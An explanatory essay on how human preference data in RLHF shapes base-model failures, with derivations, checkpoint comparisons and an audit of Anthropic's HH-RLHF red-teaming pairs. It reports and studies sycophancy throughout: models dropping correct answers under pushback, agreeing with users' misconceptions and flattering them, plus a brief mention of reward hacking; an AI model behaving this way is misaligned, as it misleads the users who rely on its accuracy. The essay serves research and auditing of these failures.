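# How the quality of human preference data decides which base-model failures RLHF reveals or conceals

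## What preference training changes in a base model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between answers. Annotators mark the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones they chose. The method suits qualities that people recognise easily but struggle to write down as a rule, such as tact or usefulness. OpenAI's InstructGPT established the standard method in 2022, and ChatGPT followed it with slight differences in data collection. The model already has faults before this training. It may repeat falsehoods from web text, go along with a user's mistakes or produce abuse, and the annotators' choices help determine what happens to each fault.

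The prompt "The Great Wall of China is the only building you can see from the Moon. Which part is easiest to spot?" contains a mistake, since nobody can see the Wall from the Moon with the naked eye. A base model, which has been pretrained on text but not trained as an assistant, might continue with two more questions about the Wall and a line of forum boilerplate. Other samples from the same model might name a stretch near Beijing or include a correction in another person's voice. An SFT model, which has also had supervised fine-tuning on example answers, might reply in one tidy paragraph that the restored section at Badaling stands out best, which corrects the format but keeps the falsehood. A preference-trained model, the product of RLHF or a related method, might reply that no part of the Wall is visible from that distance, or it might praise the question and recommend Badaling more warmly.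 Which reply it gives depends a good deal on what the annotators picked when they saw similar prompts.

Those continuations are invented, but the change of form is easy to observe. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompts two models with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base answers George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a remark about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant model with full post-training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

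### The training pipeline

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Such a model tends to reproduce the patterns in its data, including harmful and biased ones (Coyne, 2026, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*). The data contains both the myth about the Wall and its correction, so a base model gives some probability to each.

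Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same prediction task but changes the text to prompts with good answers attached. The training loss counts only the answer tokens, so the model learns to write replies, not questions. InstructGPT needed roughly 10,000 such examples, while Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them written by other models.

The developer next collects preference pairs, each consisting of one prompt and two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. When several annotators judge the same pair, the developer has to combine their verdicts, often by majority vote, which records a three-to-two vote the same way as a five-to-nil vote.

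The pairs train a reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number for any prompt and answer. The standard way to fit it uses the Bradley-Terry model of choice:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the chosen answer, y⁻ the rejected one and r the reward. The probability that a judge prefers one answer depends only on how far its score exceeds the other's. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as likely as possible, without using the annotators' reasons. If 73% of annotators prefer the answer that recommends Badaling, the best-fitting reward model scores it one point above the correction.

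In the last step the model generates answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the weights towards higher scores. Left unchecked, this would push the model into any odd text that happens to score well, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − (1/β) · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

The starting model is π₀ and the model in training is π. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved: it averages, over answers from π, the logarithm of how much likelier π makes each answer than π₀ did. In plain words, training seeks high reward and pays for every departure from the starting model. The factor β is the optimisation strength, and a large β makes departures cheap. (Lambert and many others use β for the weight of the penalty, which is the inverse, so a large β in their work means weak optimisation.)

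This problem has an exact solution. Written out, the objective equals a constant minus 1/β times the KL divergence between π and one particular distribution. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best π is that distribution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

The new probability of an answer is its old probability times the exponential of β times its reward, and Z(x) rescales the results to sum to one.

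The effect of preference training depends heavily on the labels. Suppose the starting model accepts the myth in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the rest, and every accepting answer scores one point more than every correcting one. The reward gap, meaning the average reward of answers that show a behaviour minus the average reward of those that do not, is then one. Acceptance rises to 40% at β = 1 and to 83% at β = 3. If the labels are reversed, the gap is minus one and acceptance falls to 8% at β = 1 and about 1% at β = 3, though it doesn't reach zero at any finite β.

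So the formula reweights answers that the starting model could already give, without adding or removing any. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that whether a behaviour becomes more or less common depends on how it covaries with reward among the starting model's answers. Real training only approximates this. Reward models learn from a finite number of pairs, and all prompts share one set of weights, so an update on travel questions can shift the answers to medical ones. The formula gives a good first guess about a failure, but the guess still has to be checked against the model itself.

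Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the same pairs without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. It turns the exact solution around. If the trained model is the starting model reweighted by reward, then the reward of an answer must equal (1/β) · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ), plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula and the shared term cancels, which leaves a loss that needs only the two models' probabilities:

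loss = −log σ( (1/β) · [ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

DPO raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, compared with their probabilities in the starting model. The labels matter just as much as before. Because the loss rewards only the difference between the two answers, in practice the probability of both can fall, with the rejected one falling further. The lost probability has to go to answers that appear nowhere in the pairs, which matters to an auditor. Lambert notes that the practical effect of this shift is not well understood.

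### What can become of a failure

Any judgement about a failure depends on the elicitation, meaning the prompts, examples and sampling settings used to bring the behaviour out. One of five things can happen to a failure, whether it is in the base model or appears later. The examples of each are invented.

- **Removed:** no tested elicitation brings the failure out after training. The base model repeated the Moon myth in a third of its samples. The trained model never does, whether the user asks plainly, insists, switches language or supplies three wrong answers first.
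- **Concealed:** the failure is rarer in ordinary use but returns under another elicitation or shows in the model's internal activations. The trained model corrects the myth in conversation and prints it when someone asks for a travel brochure.
- **Revealed:** the failure was rare or latent in the base model and is plainly visible afterwards. The base model flattered the questioner in one sample out of 200, and the trained model does so in half.
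- **Introduced:** the trained model has a failure of which nobody found a trace in the base model. It refuses to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program, and no sampling of the base model yields such a refusal.
- **Untouched:** the rate is the same before and after. Both models slip on the same unit conversions, perhaps because no pair contained one.

Training can also make a failure more or less common without changing its kind, so the rates belong next to the label. Whether a failure is labeled revealed or introduced depends on how thoroughly the auditor samples the base model. If the base model produces flattery in 1 of 200 samples, an auditor who draws 50 will see none 78% of the time and will wrongly record the flattery as introduced by training.

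A drop in bad answers after training doesn't show whether a failure was removed, concealed or replaced by another. Suppose the myth appears in 30% of answers to plainly worded questions before training and in none of 500 afterwards. That result fits removal, but it fits concealment equally well if nobody tried the brochure prompt. The trained model may also have become so vague that the grader finds nothing to mark wrong, which would be a new failure.

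An average can also hide changes in which questions a model gives way on. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints (saved copies of a model at some stage of training) from 30 open model lineages. They wrote a verdict on a short moral story as the assistant's reply, had the user push back, and measured how much more often the model dropped the verdict than after a neutral remark. The average effect of an opposing opinion changed modestly from base model to released model, rising in some lineages and falling in others, with a median change of 0.11 on a scale of flip probabilities. The pattern of questions on which the models gave way changed more. For six released models, the base model's pattern removed at most 15% of the error in predicting the final pattern, after adjusting for verdicts that flip without pressure, while the pattern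 at the model's DPO checkpoint removed 85% to 98%. Five models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT, kept more of the base model's pattern.

Their measure counts a change of verdict whether the planted verdict was right or wrong, so it measures yielding rather than error. Even so, the finding is a serious warning for anyone who compares two averages, because the rate can fall even when the trained model has new failures on questions that the base model handled well.

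### Why an auditor needs three checkpoints

In much of the literature on preference training, "base" means the model at the start of this training, which is normally the SFT model. Shapira and colleagues define their base as a fixed reference policy, and in their test of optimisation pressure it is an instruction-tuned model. They find more agreement with users' false beliefs after RLHF than before it. Because this finding covers the step from SFT to RLHF, an auditor can't use it to determine whether the pretrained model had the fault, or whether SFT had already increased or reduced it.

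Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, show how much the choice of starting point matters. They ran three tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) on every main checkpoint of three open models. These are their percentages for OLMo 3 7B, whose final version also went through reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks:

| Test | Base | SFT | After DPO | Final |
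|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer under pushback | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Validates the user when giving advice | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |

On the pushback test, SFT cut the failure rate by 17.9 points and the later stages raised it by 7.4, leaving the final model 10.5 points below the base model. Comparing the final model with only the base model or only the SFT model would miss this reversal. On the opinion test, DPO added 2.2 points and the stage after it added 11.7, so it would be a mistake to attribute the whole rise since SFT to the preference pairs.

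An audit therefore needs at least the base model, the SFT model and the model immediately after preference training. If another training stage follows, as in OLMo 3, the released model is a fourth checkpoint and cannot replace the third. The base model's results also need some caution, because base models often produce text that no grader can score. Yang and colleagues filtered out incoherent output, and their base figures on the advice test cover only coherent responses.

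Across all three models and all three tests, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, and the average increase in those four was 4.2 points. The authors conclude that human preferences may be less to blame than developers' choices of training data. The claim about human preferences goes further than the evidence because, according to Lambert, the preference data for all three models are synthetic. For OLMo 3 and SmolLM3, the chosen answers came from a large Qwen model and the rejected ones from a very small one. The comparison is good evidence about the preference stage in these recipes, but human annotators had little part in it.

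### Human labels in current post-training

Preference labels now often come from a model instead of a person. Lambert puts the cost of one human preference label in 2026 at a dollar or more, against less than a cent for a label from a strong model, and most popular open datasets for DPO rely on a model as the judge. Developers also use AI feedback in other forms. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, a model picks the better answer using a written principle. With rubrics, a model grades each answer against a list of criteria written for that prompt. Developers still use human labels too. NVIDIA has mixed them with model feedback in several recipes, and Lambert reports that companies regard their human data as a major advantage. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, while synthetic labels are consistent but more biased. This is only roughly true, because annotators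 who reliably prefer answers that agree with them are also biased.

The term RLHF is now used more loosely. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, includes a stage called RLHF that involves no new human judgments. It takes its prompts from HH-RLHF, a well-known set of human comparisons, but ignores the human labels in training and gets every reward from an existing open reward model. An auditor who read only the dataset's name would inspect labels that training never used, and would miss the preferences that went into the reward model.

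Other developers train partly without preference data. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scores an answer with a program, for instance by running tests on code or checking a sum. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) justifies this choice on the grounds that every training prompt had an unambiguous automatic check, so a learned reward model would only have added noise. Many recipes use several of these signals in turn. Tülu 3 was trained first on supervised examples, then on about a million preference pairs, and then on some 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards.

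By 2026, several developers had added a further step. They train specialist models, then train one final model to match the specialists' token probabilities on text the final model generates. Lambert counts nine specialists behind Kimi K3 and more than ten behind DeepSeek V4. The final model can pick up a specialist's habit even if no annotator compared two of the final model's answers.

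## How labels raise or lower a behaviour the base model already has

Annotators who compare two replies to a mistaken user sometimes pick the one that agrees with the mistake. Shapira and colleagues worked out how such choices affect the trained model, using sycophancy as their case. They define it narrowly, as agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or hinted at, so a model that gets a date wrong without any hint from the user is ignorant rather than sycophantic. They first calculate how training on a given reward changes the rate of a behaviour, then trace the reward back to the labels.

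### From reward to behaviour

The calculation starts from the exact solution for the trained model, which gives each answer the weight w = e^(β · r(x, y)). Let g be any number that measures a behaviour, here 1 for an answer that agrees with the false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. The average of g over the trained model's answers is then a weighted average over the starting model's answers:

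E_π[g] = E₀[g · w] / E₀[w]

E₀ stands for an average over answers from the starting model, and E₀[w] is the rescaling term Z(x). To get the change, subtract the old average E₀[g] and put everything over one denominator:

E_π[g] − E₀[g] = ( E₀[g · w] − E₀[g] · E₀[w] ) / E₀[w]

The numerator is the textbook definition of a covariance, so

E_π[g] − E₀[g] = Cov₀(g, w) / Z(x)

This is the covariance theorem. Z(x) is always positive, so a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with weight among the starting model's answers. The derivation holds whatever g measures, including refusals, bullet points or swearing.

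For a yes/no behaviour the covariance takes a simpler form. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree, m₁ the average weight of those answers and m₀ the average weight of the corrections. Then E₀[g · w] = p · m₁ and Z(x) = p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀, and substituting gives

change in the rate = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

An equivalent version is easier to use by hand: training multiplies the odds of agreement, p / (1 − p), by m₁ / m₀.

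The factor p(1 − p) explains why training barely changes a behaviour that the starting model almost never shows. It is 0.25 when agreement and correction are equally common, 0.16 when the model agrees in 20% of answers, and about 0.001 when it agrees in 0.1%. Training moves probability from low-scoring answers to high-scoring ones, so when nearly every answer is a correction, there is little agreement to reinforce. The factor is just as small when the model almost always agrees, and labels that favour correction then have few corrections to reinforce. Shapira and colleagues point out that a starting model that gives the right answer whatever the user believes is nearly immune to a biased reward. That holds only for moderate β, because m₁ / m₀ can grow exponentially with β.

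When training is light (small β), e^(β · r) is close to 1 + β · r, and the change in the rate is close to β · p(1 − p) times the reward gap. The sign of the reward gap therefore determines whether the rate rises or falls.

### From labels to reward

Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can determine how high the reward model scores one group relative to the other. A comparison between two agreeing answers is evidence about which of them should score higher. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every agreeing answer would not change the fitted probability for any pair of agreeing answers. The same is true of comparisons between two corrections.

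Shapira and colleagues summarise the labels on these pairs in a mixed-pair bias statistic:

B(x) = average over mixed pairs of ln( q / (1 − q) )

Here q is the probability that an annotator prefers the agreeing answer in a given pair. The logarithm converts q into the score difference that would produce it under the Bradley-Terry model. The average is over pairs formed by drawing one agreeing answer and one correction at random from the starting model. If some set of scores reproduces the annotators' preferences exactly, then with unlimited labels the reward gap equals B(x).

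In the Great Wall example, which uses invented numbers, the reward gap can be calculated from the labels. If 73% of the labels on every mixed pair favour agreement, the gap is about 1, and a model that starts at 20% agreement again reaches 40% at β = 1. The table also covers other settings, including a model that agrees in only 0.1% of its answers.

| Starting rate of agreement | Labels on mixed pairs | Rate at β = 1 | Rate at β = 2 |
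|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73% favour agreement | 40% | 65% |
| 20% | 73% favour correction | 8% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 73% favour agreement | 0.27% | 0.73% |
| 0.1% | 73% favour correction | 0.04% | 0.01% |

Random label errors would pull the 73% towards 50% and so weaken all of these changes. Agreement doubles in the model that starts at 20%. It grows 2.7 times in the model that starts at 0.1%, but still reaches only about a quarter of one percent. With this gap, raising it to 40% would take a β of 6.5. Hard enough training can therefore make a rare failure common, and an auditor would then record it as revealed.

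The trained model can also favour a behaviour more often than the annotators did. If the model starts out agreeing half the time and the labels favour agreement 73% of the time, the trained model agrees 73% of the time at β = 1 and 88% at β = 2. The training objective does not require the model to match the proportion of people who preferred each kind of answer.

### Why a majority can mislead

Shapira and colleagues prove that the sign of the gap can differ from the majority of labels on mixed pairs, because a few very lopsided pairs can outweigh many mild ones. Suppose nine in ten of the agreeing answers are harmless and beat corrections 65% of the time, while the remaining tenth tell the user to stop taking a prescribed medicine and win one comparison in a thousand. The log-odds are +0.62 for the harmless answers and −6.9 for the dangerous ones, so B(x) = 0.9 × 0.62 − 0.1 × 6.9 = −0.13.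 The average agreeing answer therefore scores below the average correction, even though agreement wins 58.5% of the labels.

In this invented case, the negative gap in average reward is a poor guide to the effect of training. Training reduces agreement only while β is below about 0.06, and at β = 1 it raises agreement from 20% to 29%. An answer can't lose more than all of its probability, however badly it scores, so as β rises the dangerous answers soon stop lowering the average weight, while the harmless ones keep gaining weight. An auditor who knows β should therefore compare m₁ with m₀ at that β, as well as comparing the average rewards.

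Rare answers with very high scores can also flip the sign. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1 and corrections score 0, except for one correction in twenty that is unusually patient and clear and scores 5. Corrections then average 0.25, which is 0.75 below agreeing answers, and at β = 0.5 agreement rises from 20% to 21%. At β = 1 it falls to 7.5%, because the excellent corrections now dominate m₀. Likewise, a few very charming agreeing answers could raise sycophancy even if the reward favours corrections on average. Such answers are easy to miss. If they make up one agreeing answer in a hundred, a sample of 64 agreeing answers has a 53% chance of containing none.

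These calculations assume that one score per answer can reproduce what annotators prefer, but real preferences can be circular. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which most annotators prefer answer b to d, d to c and c to b. In this case, B(x) is +0.32 but the gap in the fitted reward is −0.07. They also give a lower bound on the gap. If the fitted win rates on mixed pairs miss the true ones by ε on average, and all of these rates lie between δ and 1 − δ, the gap is at least B(x) − ε / (δ(1 − δ)). With an average miss of five percentage points and rates between 10% and 90%, the subtracted term is about 0.56, so the bound guarantees a positive gap only when B(x) is larger than that.

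The rule about mixed pairs also assumes that the reward for one prompt can take any value without affecting the others, but real models share weights across prompts. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that models can pick up sycophantic agreement from preference data on neutral subjects, depending on which teacher model generated the data. The test used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, each followed by one of 11 challenges from the user, such as a demand to admit the mistake. An auditor who finds no mixed pairs in a dataset therefore can't conclude that it won't affect sycophancy.

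### What annotators' labels favour

The algebra does not determine whether real labels raise or lower a given behaviour. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each of 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. It compared them on 23 features, including truthfulness, assertiveness and whether an answer matches the user's beliefs. They fitted a logistic regression to predict the annotator's choice from these features. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter preference model (another name for a reward model) trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that probability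 by more than about six percentage points.

Six points is a modest effect. If labellers prefer the agreeing answer 56% of the time, the reward gap is 0.24, which would raise agreement from 20% to 24% at β = 1 and to about 45% at β = 5. The estimate also holds the other features equal, which is impossible when the user's belief is false, because the agreeing answer is then less truthful. In those pairs, which are the ones that matter for sycophancy, the effects of agreement and truthfulness oppose each other, and the regression alone doesn't show which is larger.

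Sharma and colleagues used the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 to compare persuasive answers that agreed with a misconception against corrections. Across 266 misconceptions, the agreeing answer scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored lower than a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher 45% of the time. The test favoured agreement because each agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

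The reward gap therefore depends on the kind of corrections the starting model writes. If its corrections are curt, even annotators who don't favour flattery may pick the answer that agrees with the user because it is more informative or better written. In that case, adding well-explained corrections to the comparisons could help more than replacing the annotators.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a larger analysis from Meta, suggests that the preference for agreement is weak overall but strong in some places. The researchers used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user's claim. They then calculated the share of pairs in which the chosen answer agreed more than the rejected one, minus the share in which it agreed less. This margin was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (votes by visitors to a public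 website) and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries.

Much of that margin came from claims that deserved agreement. On valid factual claims, for instance, it was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Whether human labels favour sycophancy therefore depends on the dataset and the topic. According to the paper, a dataset with many valid claims can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to associate agreement with reward more broadly.

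Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias arises because annotators may favour answers that match their own beliefs. An annotator who shares the user's misconception would then favour the answer that agrees with it. The effect should be strongest when people label answers to their own prompts, so the researchers expect these labels to produce more sycophantic models than labels from independent annotators. They did not test this. Chatbot Arena, where people vote on replies to their own questions, does have the large margin on invalid moral claims. But the three datasets also differ in their prompts, candidate answers and instructions, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of who wrote the prompt. The crowdworkers in the misconception test were independent of the user and still sometimes chose the agreeing answer, which suggests that labelling one's own prompts is at most part of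 the cause.

### Measuring the gap in reward models

Shapira and colleagues looked for the gap in three public reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. They used prompts from SycophancyEval, a test set that Sharma and colleagues built from factual questions. In some prompts the user tentatively suggests an answer, and in others replies to the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. That share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

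On most prompts, then, the reward favoured correction. The change in the overall rate of agreement depends on the sizes of the gaps and how often the starting model agrees, as well as on the share of gaps that are positive. Suppose a model agrees 20% of the time on every prompt, with a gap of +1 on 35% of prompts and −1 on the rest. At β = 1, its average rate of agreement only falls from 20% to 19.6%, although agreement doubles on about a third of the prompts. Reporting gaps by prompt or topic is therefore much safer than reporting one average.

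The forced answers are a weakness of this measurement. The theorem concerns the answers that the starting model gives without special instructions, and an instruction to support the user may add an encouraging tone as well as agreement. The authors did not control for length or sentiment, and they acknowledge that the reward models may have scored the tone. At least one of the prompts contains no false belief, because the user only asks for the model's favourite colour and guesses blue. Because the authors forced equal numbers of agreeing and correcting answers, the sample cannot be used to estimate p. An auditor who copies the method has to measure p separately with ordinary sampling.

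### Best-of-N as a test of the reward

Best-of-N selection shows what a reward favours without any training. A model generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring answer wins. The covariance theorem has an exact counterpart here:

change in the rate = N · Cov₀( g, U^(N − 1) )

U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the given answer. Only the ranking matters, so a tiny gap in scores can have a large effect. If every agreeing answer outscored every correction by a tiny margin, a model that agrees in 20% of its answers would agree in 59% of the selected answers at N = 4 and in 97% at N = 16. Training with a KL penalty would hardly change that model at ordinary values of β, because the effect of that training depends on the size of the gap.

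Shapira and colleagues sorted their prompts by the sign of the measured gap, then ran best-of-N on a different model, an SFT model that answered without the forcing instructions. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative gap. The forced answers therefore predicted the direction of change in another model's ordinary answers, which somewhat eases the concern about style. But the researchers used the same reward model to measure the gap and to select answers, so this was a fairly weak test.

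They have less evidence from training itself. They compared one open SFT model with a version trained further using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and the PPO version was more sycophantic. With only one pair, they can't tell whether the reward or another part of the training recipe caused the difference. They also note that limited model capacity and reward hacking, among other factors, could alter the effect in practice.

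Sharma and colleagues showed earlier that best-of-N and reinforcement learning can move the same behaviour in opposite directions. In one test, they counted how often a model repeated a user's wrong attribution of a poem without correcting it. This failure became rarer when the Claude 2 preference model chose among up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3, but more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning against the same preference model. The starting models and training prompts differed, so the results don't contradict the theorem. But they mean a reassuring best-of-N result on one model is weak evidence about another model after training.

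Selection also can't supply an answer the model never gives. Sharma and colleagues prompted a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 answers to each misconception, and picked one using an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. On the hardest misconceptions, about a quarter of the chosen answers were still sycophantic, presumably because none of the samples contained a correction. When the Claude 2 preference model was the judge, about three quarters of the chosen answers were sycophantic.

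### Evidence from training runs

In the cleanest training experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues varied only the reward. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct 40 times, using rewards from a language-model judge in place of human labels. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness or social harmony, one run used a grading rubric that emphasised the value and another used a rubric for its opposite. They then measured how often each model failed to challenge claims it should have challenged. After 1,000 steps, the average rate was 39.9% in the runs that emphasised a value and 36.9% in their counterparts, and it was higher in the emphasising run for all 20 values. The average difference had grown from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.1 at step 250 and 1.7 at step 500, as one would expect if longer training has the same effect as a larger β.

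This is good evidence that biasing the reward causes a matching change in the model, but it is little evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary RLHF. The team deliberately picked values that made the judge favour sycophantic answers, and the difference was still only three points. When they tried 20 random values, the effects went both ways.

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons by Yang and colleagues, which is another reason to expect modest effects. Yet the preference data leaned towards sycophancy in all three models. Yang and colleagues extracted a direction in each model's activations that separates agreement with a user's opinion from disagreement, and the chosen answers scored higher along it, on average, than the rejected ones. One possible explanation for the small effect is that the score may also pick up tone, since the datasets that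 scored highest were full of words like "glad" and "fun". The starting rates matter too. SmolLM3 already sided with the user's opinion 91.8% of the time after SFT, where p(1 − p) is less than half its value at 20%, and the preference stage left that rate unchanged. No experiment has yet separated these explanations.

A developer can also enlarge a small bias by weighting one feedback signal more heavily than the others. OpenAI gave roughly this explanation for the flattering responses of a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025.

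### Correcting the reward

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops training from making sycophancy more common. It subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

λ = (1/β) · ln( m₁ / m₀ ), or zero if that is negative

In the example with a 20% starting rate and 73% of labels in favour of agreement, λ is about 1. The penalty cancels the bias in the labels and keeps agreement at 20%. The authors prove that, among models no more sycophantic than the starting one, the corrected model is the closest in KL divergence to the model that training would have produced without the penalty. A separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, so they also describe a version with one penalty for all prompts, which keeps the average rate steady but lets the rate on individual prompts rise or fall.

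They did not train a model with this correction. They point to a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N, but it is still unknown whether the minimal version preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than a cruder penalty. The correction also does not reduce the 20% rate that was there before training, and it needs a detector that recognises agreement with a false belief, including by hint or selective emphasis. If the model learns forms of agreement that the detector misses, the measured rate will stay at 20% while the true rate rises.

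## Checking what the preference pairs contain

A preference label shows which of two answers an annotator picked, but not whether either answer was any good. If a user asks how to rob a petrol station and both answers help, the less harmful plan still enters the dataset as the chosen answer. From the labels alone, that pair looks the same as one in which a clear refusal beat a set of instructions. An auditor therefore has to read the answers, which takes five steps:

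1. Group the prompts by topic and sample pairs from every group, because a purely random sample will contain few pairs on the smaller topics.
2. Grade each chosen and each rejected answer on its own, for instance as acceptable, unhelpful or harmful, without knowing which one the annotator picked.
3. Count the pairs in which neither answer is acceptable.
4. For each known failure of the base model, count the pairs in which one answer shows the failure and the other doesn't.
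5. Count how often each topic and each social group appears in each part of the dataset.

Even if none of 300 randomly sampled pairs contrasts a response that shows the failure with one that doesn't, the true share of such pairs could still be nearly 1%, or about 400 in a dataset of 42,000. A keyword search of the whole dataset is an easy second check.

### The audit of Anthropic's HH dataset

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) did most of this for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. The training set has 160,800 pairs, about 73% of them in the helpful part. For the helpful part, crowdworkers asked a model for help and picked the more helpful of two answers. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour (red-teaming) and picked the more harmful answer. The dataset lists the less harmful answer as "chosen".

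The researchers sorted the red-teaming prompts into ten topics with a clustering algorithm. Most topics were predictable, such as theft, drugs, violence and racist language. One cluster held prompts that were unlikely to provoke anything harmful, including a question about whether time flows only forward. The dataset has no label for severity, so a joke about alphabet soup counts as much in training as a request for help with a violent crime.

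They then read 400 conversations to work out a set of categories, and applied the categories to a random tenth of the harmless part, about 4,200 conversations. These are their grades for the chosen answers:

| Grade | What the assistant did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refused for safety reasons, or explained why the request was harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Wrote nonsense, repeated the request or failed to understand it | 44.5% |
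| Harmful | Helped with the request or expressed a harmful opinion, though less harmfully than the alternative | 43.7% |

In one pair, a user who claims to be a detective wants to frame someone for murder and suggests a homeless man who is already in jail. The rejected answer proposes accusing the man of an earlier killing as well. The chosen answer asks whether the detective has any homeless friends to choose from instead. The annotator may well have ranked the two correctly, but a developer wouldn't want a model to give either answer.

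The researchers graded only the chosen answers, so the exact number of pairs without an acceptable answer is unknown. If the annotators' comparisons were right, every harmful chosen answer was chosen over a worse one, so at least 43.7% of the pairs have no acceptable answer. The share is at most 88.2%, because the chosen answer was acceptable in the other 11.8%. Grading the rejected answers too would narrow this range and show how often annotators passed over a good refusal.

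The grades are also uncertain because the researchers did the grading themselves and graded each conversation only once. When they regraded 400 conversations, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.50. With these category proportions, that means the two grades matched about 70% of the time. The category totals hardly changed, although the published counts for the two rounds add up to 813 instead of 800, so at least one is a misprint. The overall split is therefore more reliable than the grade of any single conversation. A classifier trained on the grades gave a similar split for the whole harmless part, but it was right on only 52% of the acceptable conversations, so it is unreliable for counting the rarest category.

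These proportions vary a good deal between safety datasets. The researchers also graded the harmlessness examples in BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks. There were only 58, of which they found 62% acceptable, 26% unhelpful and 12% harmful. In BeaverTails, a larger preference dataset built on HH prompts, annotators checked every answer against 14 categories of harm. About 45% of the preferred answers were harmful there too, but each is labeled as harmful, so a developer can filter them out.

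### How the instructions and source models shaped the pairs

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) introduced the HH data in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They wanted to test a training method, not to define harm, so they mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), a related Anthropic paper, describes the task in more detail. Workers received a short list of example topics and an open-ended instruction to "make the AI behave badly". After each turn, they chose the more harmful of two replies.

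This question doesn't cover usefulness. A string of punctuation marks harms nobody, so a worker who followed the instruction had no reason to rank it below a thoughtful refusal. Workers could also choose only between the answers they were shown. Many of these came from Anthropic's initial models, which had not yet been trained on this feedback and often helped with the request or lost track of the conversation. The interface gave workers no way to record that both replies were bad.

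Bai and colleagues note that the helpfulness conversations move "up" in desirability with each choice, while the harmlessness conversations move "down" because workers kept choosing the more harmful reply. The researchers chose this design to explore bad behaviour thoroughly, but they warned that such data are "likely not ideal for teaching good behavior". A wide range of bad answers is useful for a model that only has to recognise harm. It becomes a problem when a developer treats the less harmful reply in a pair as an example of what an assistant should write.

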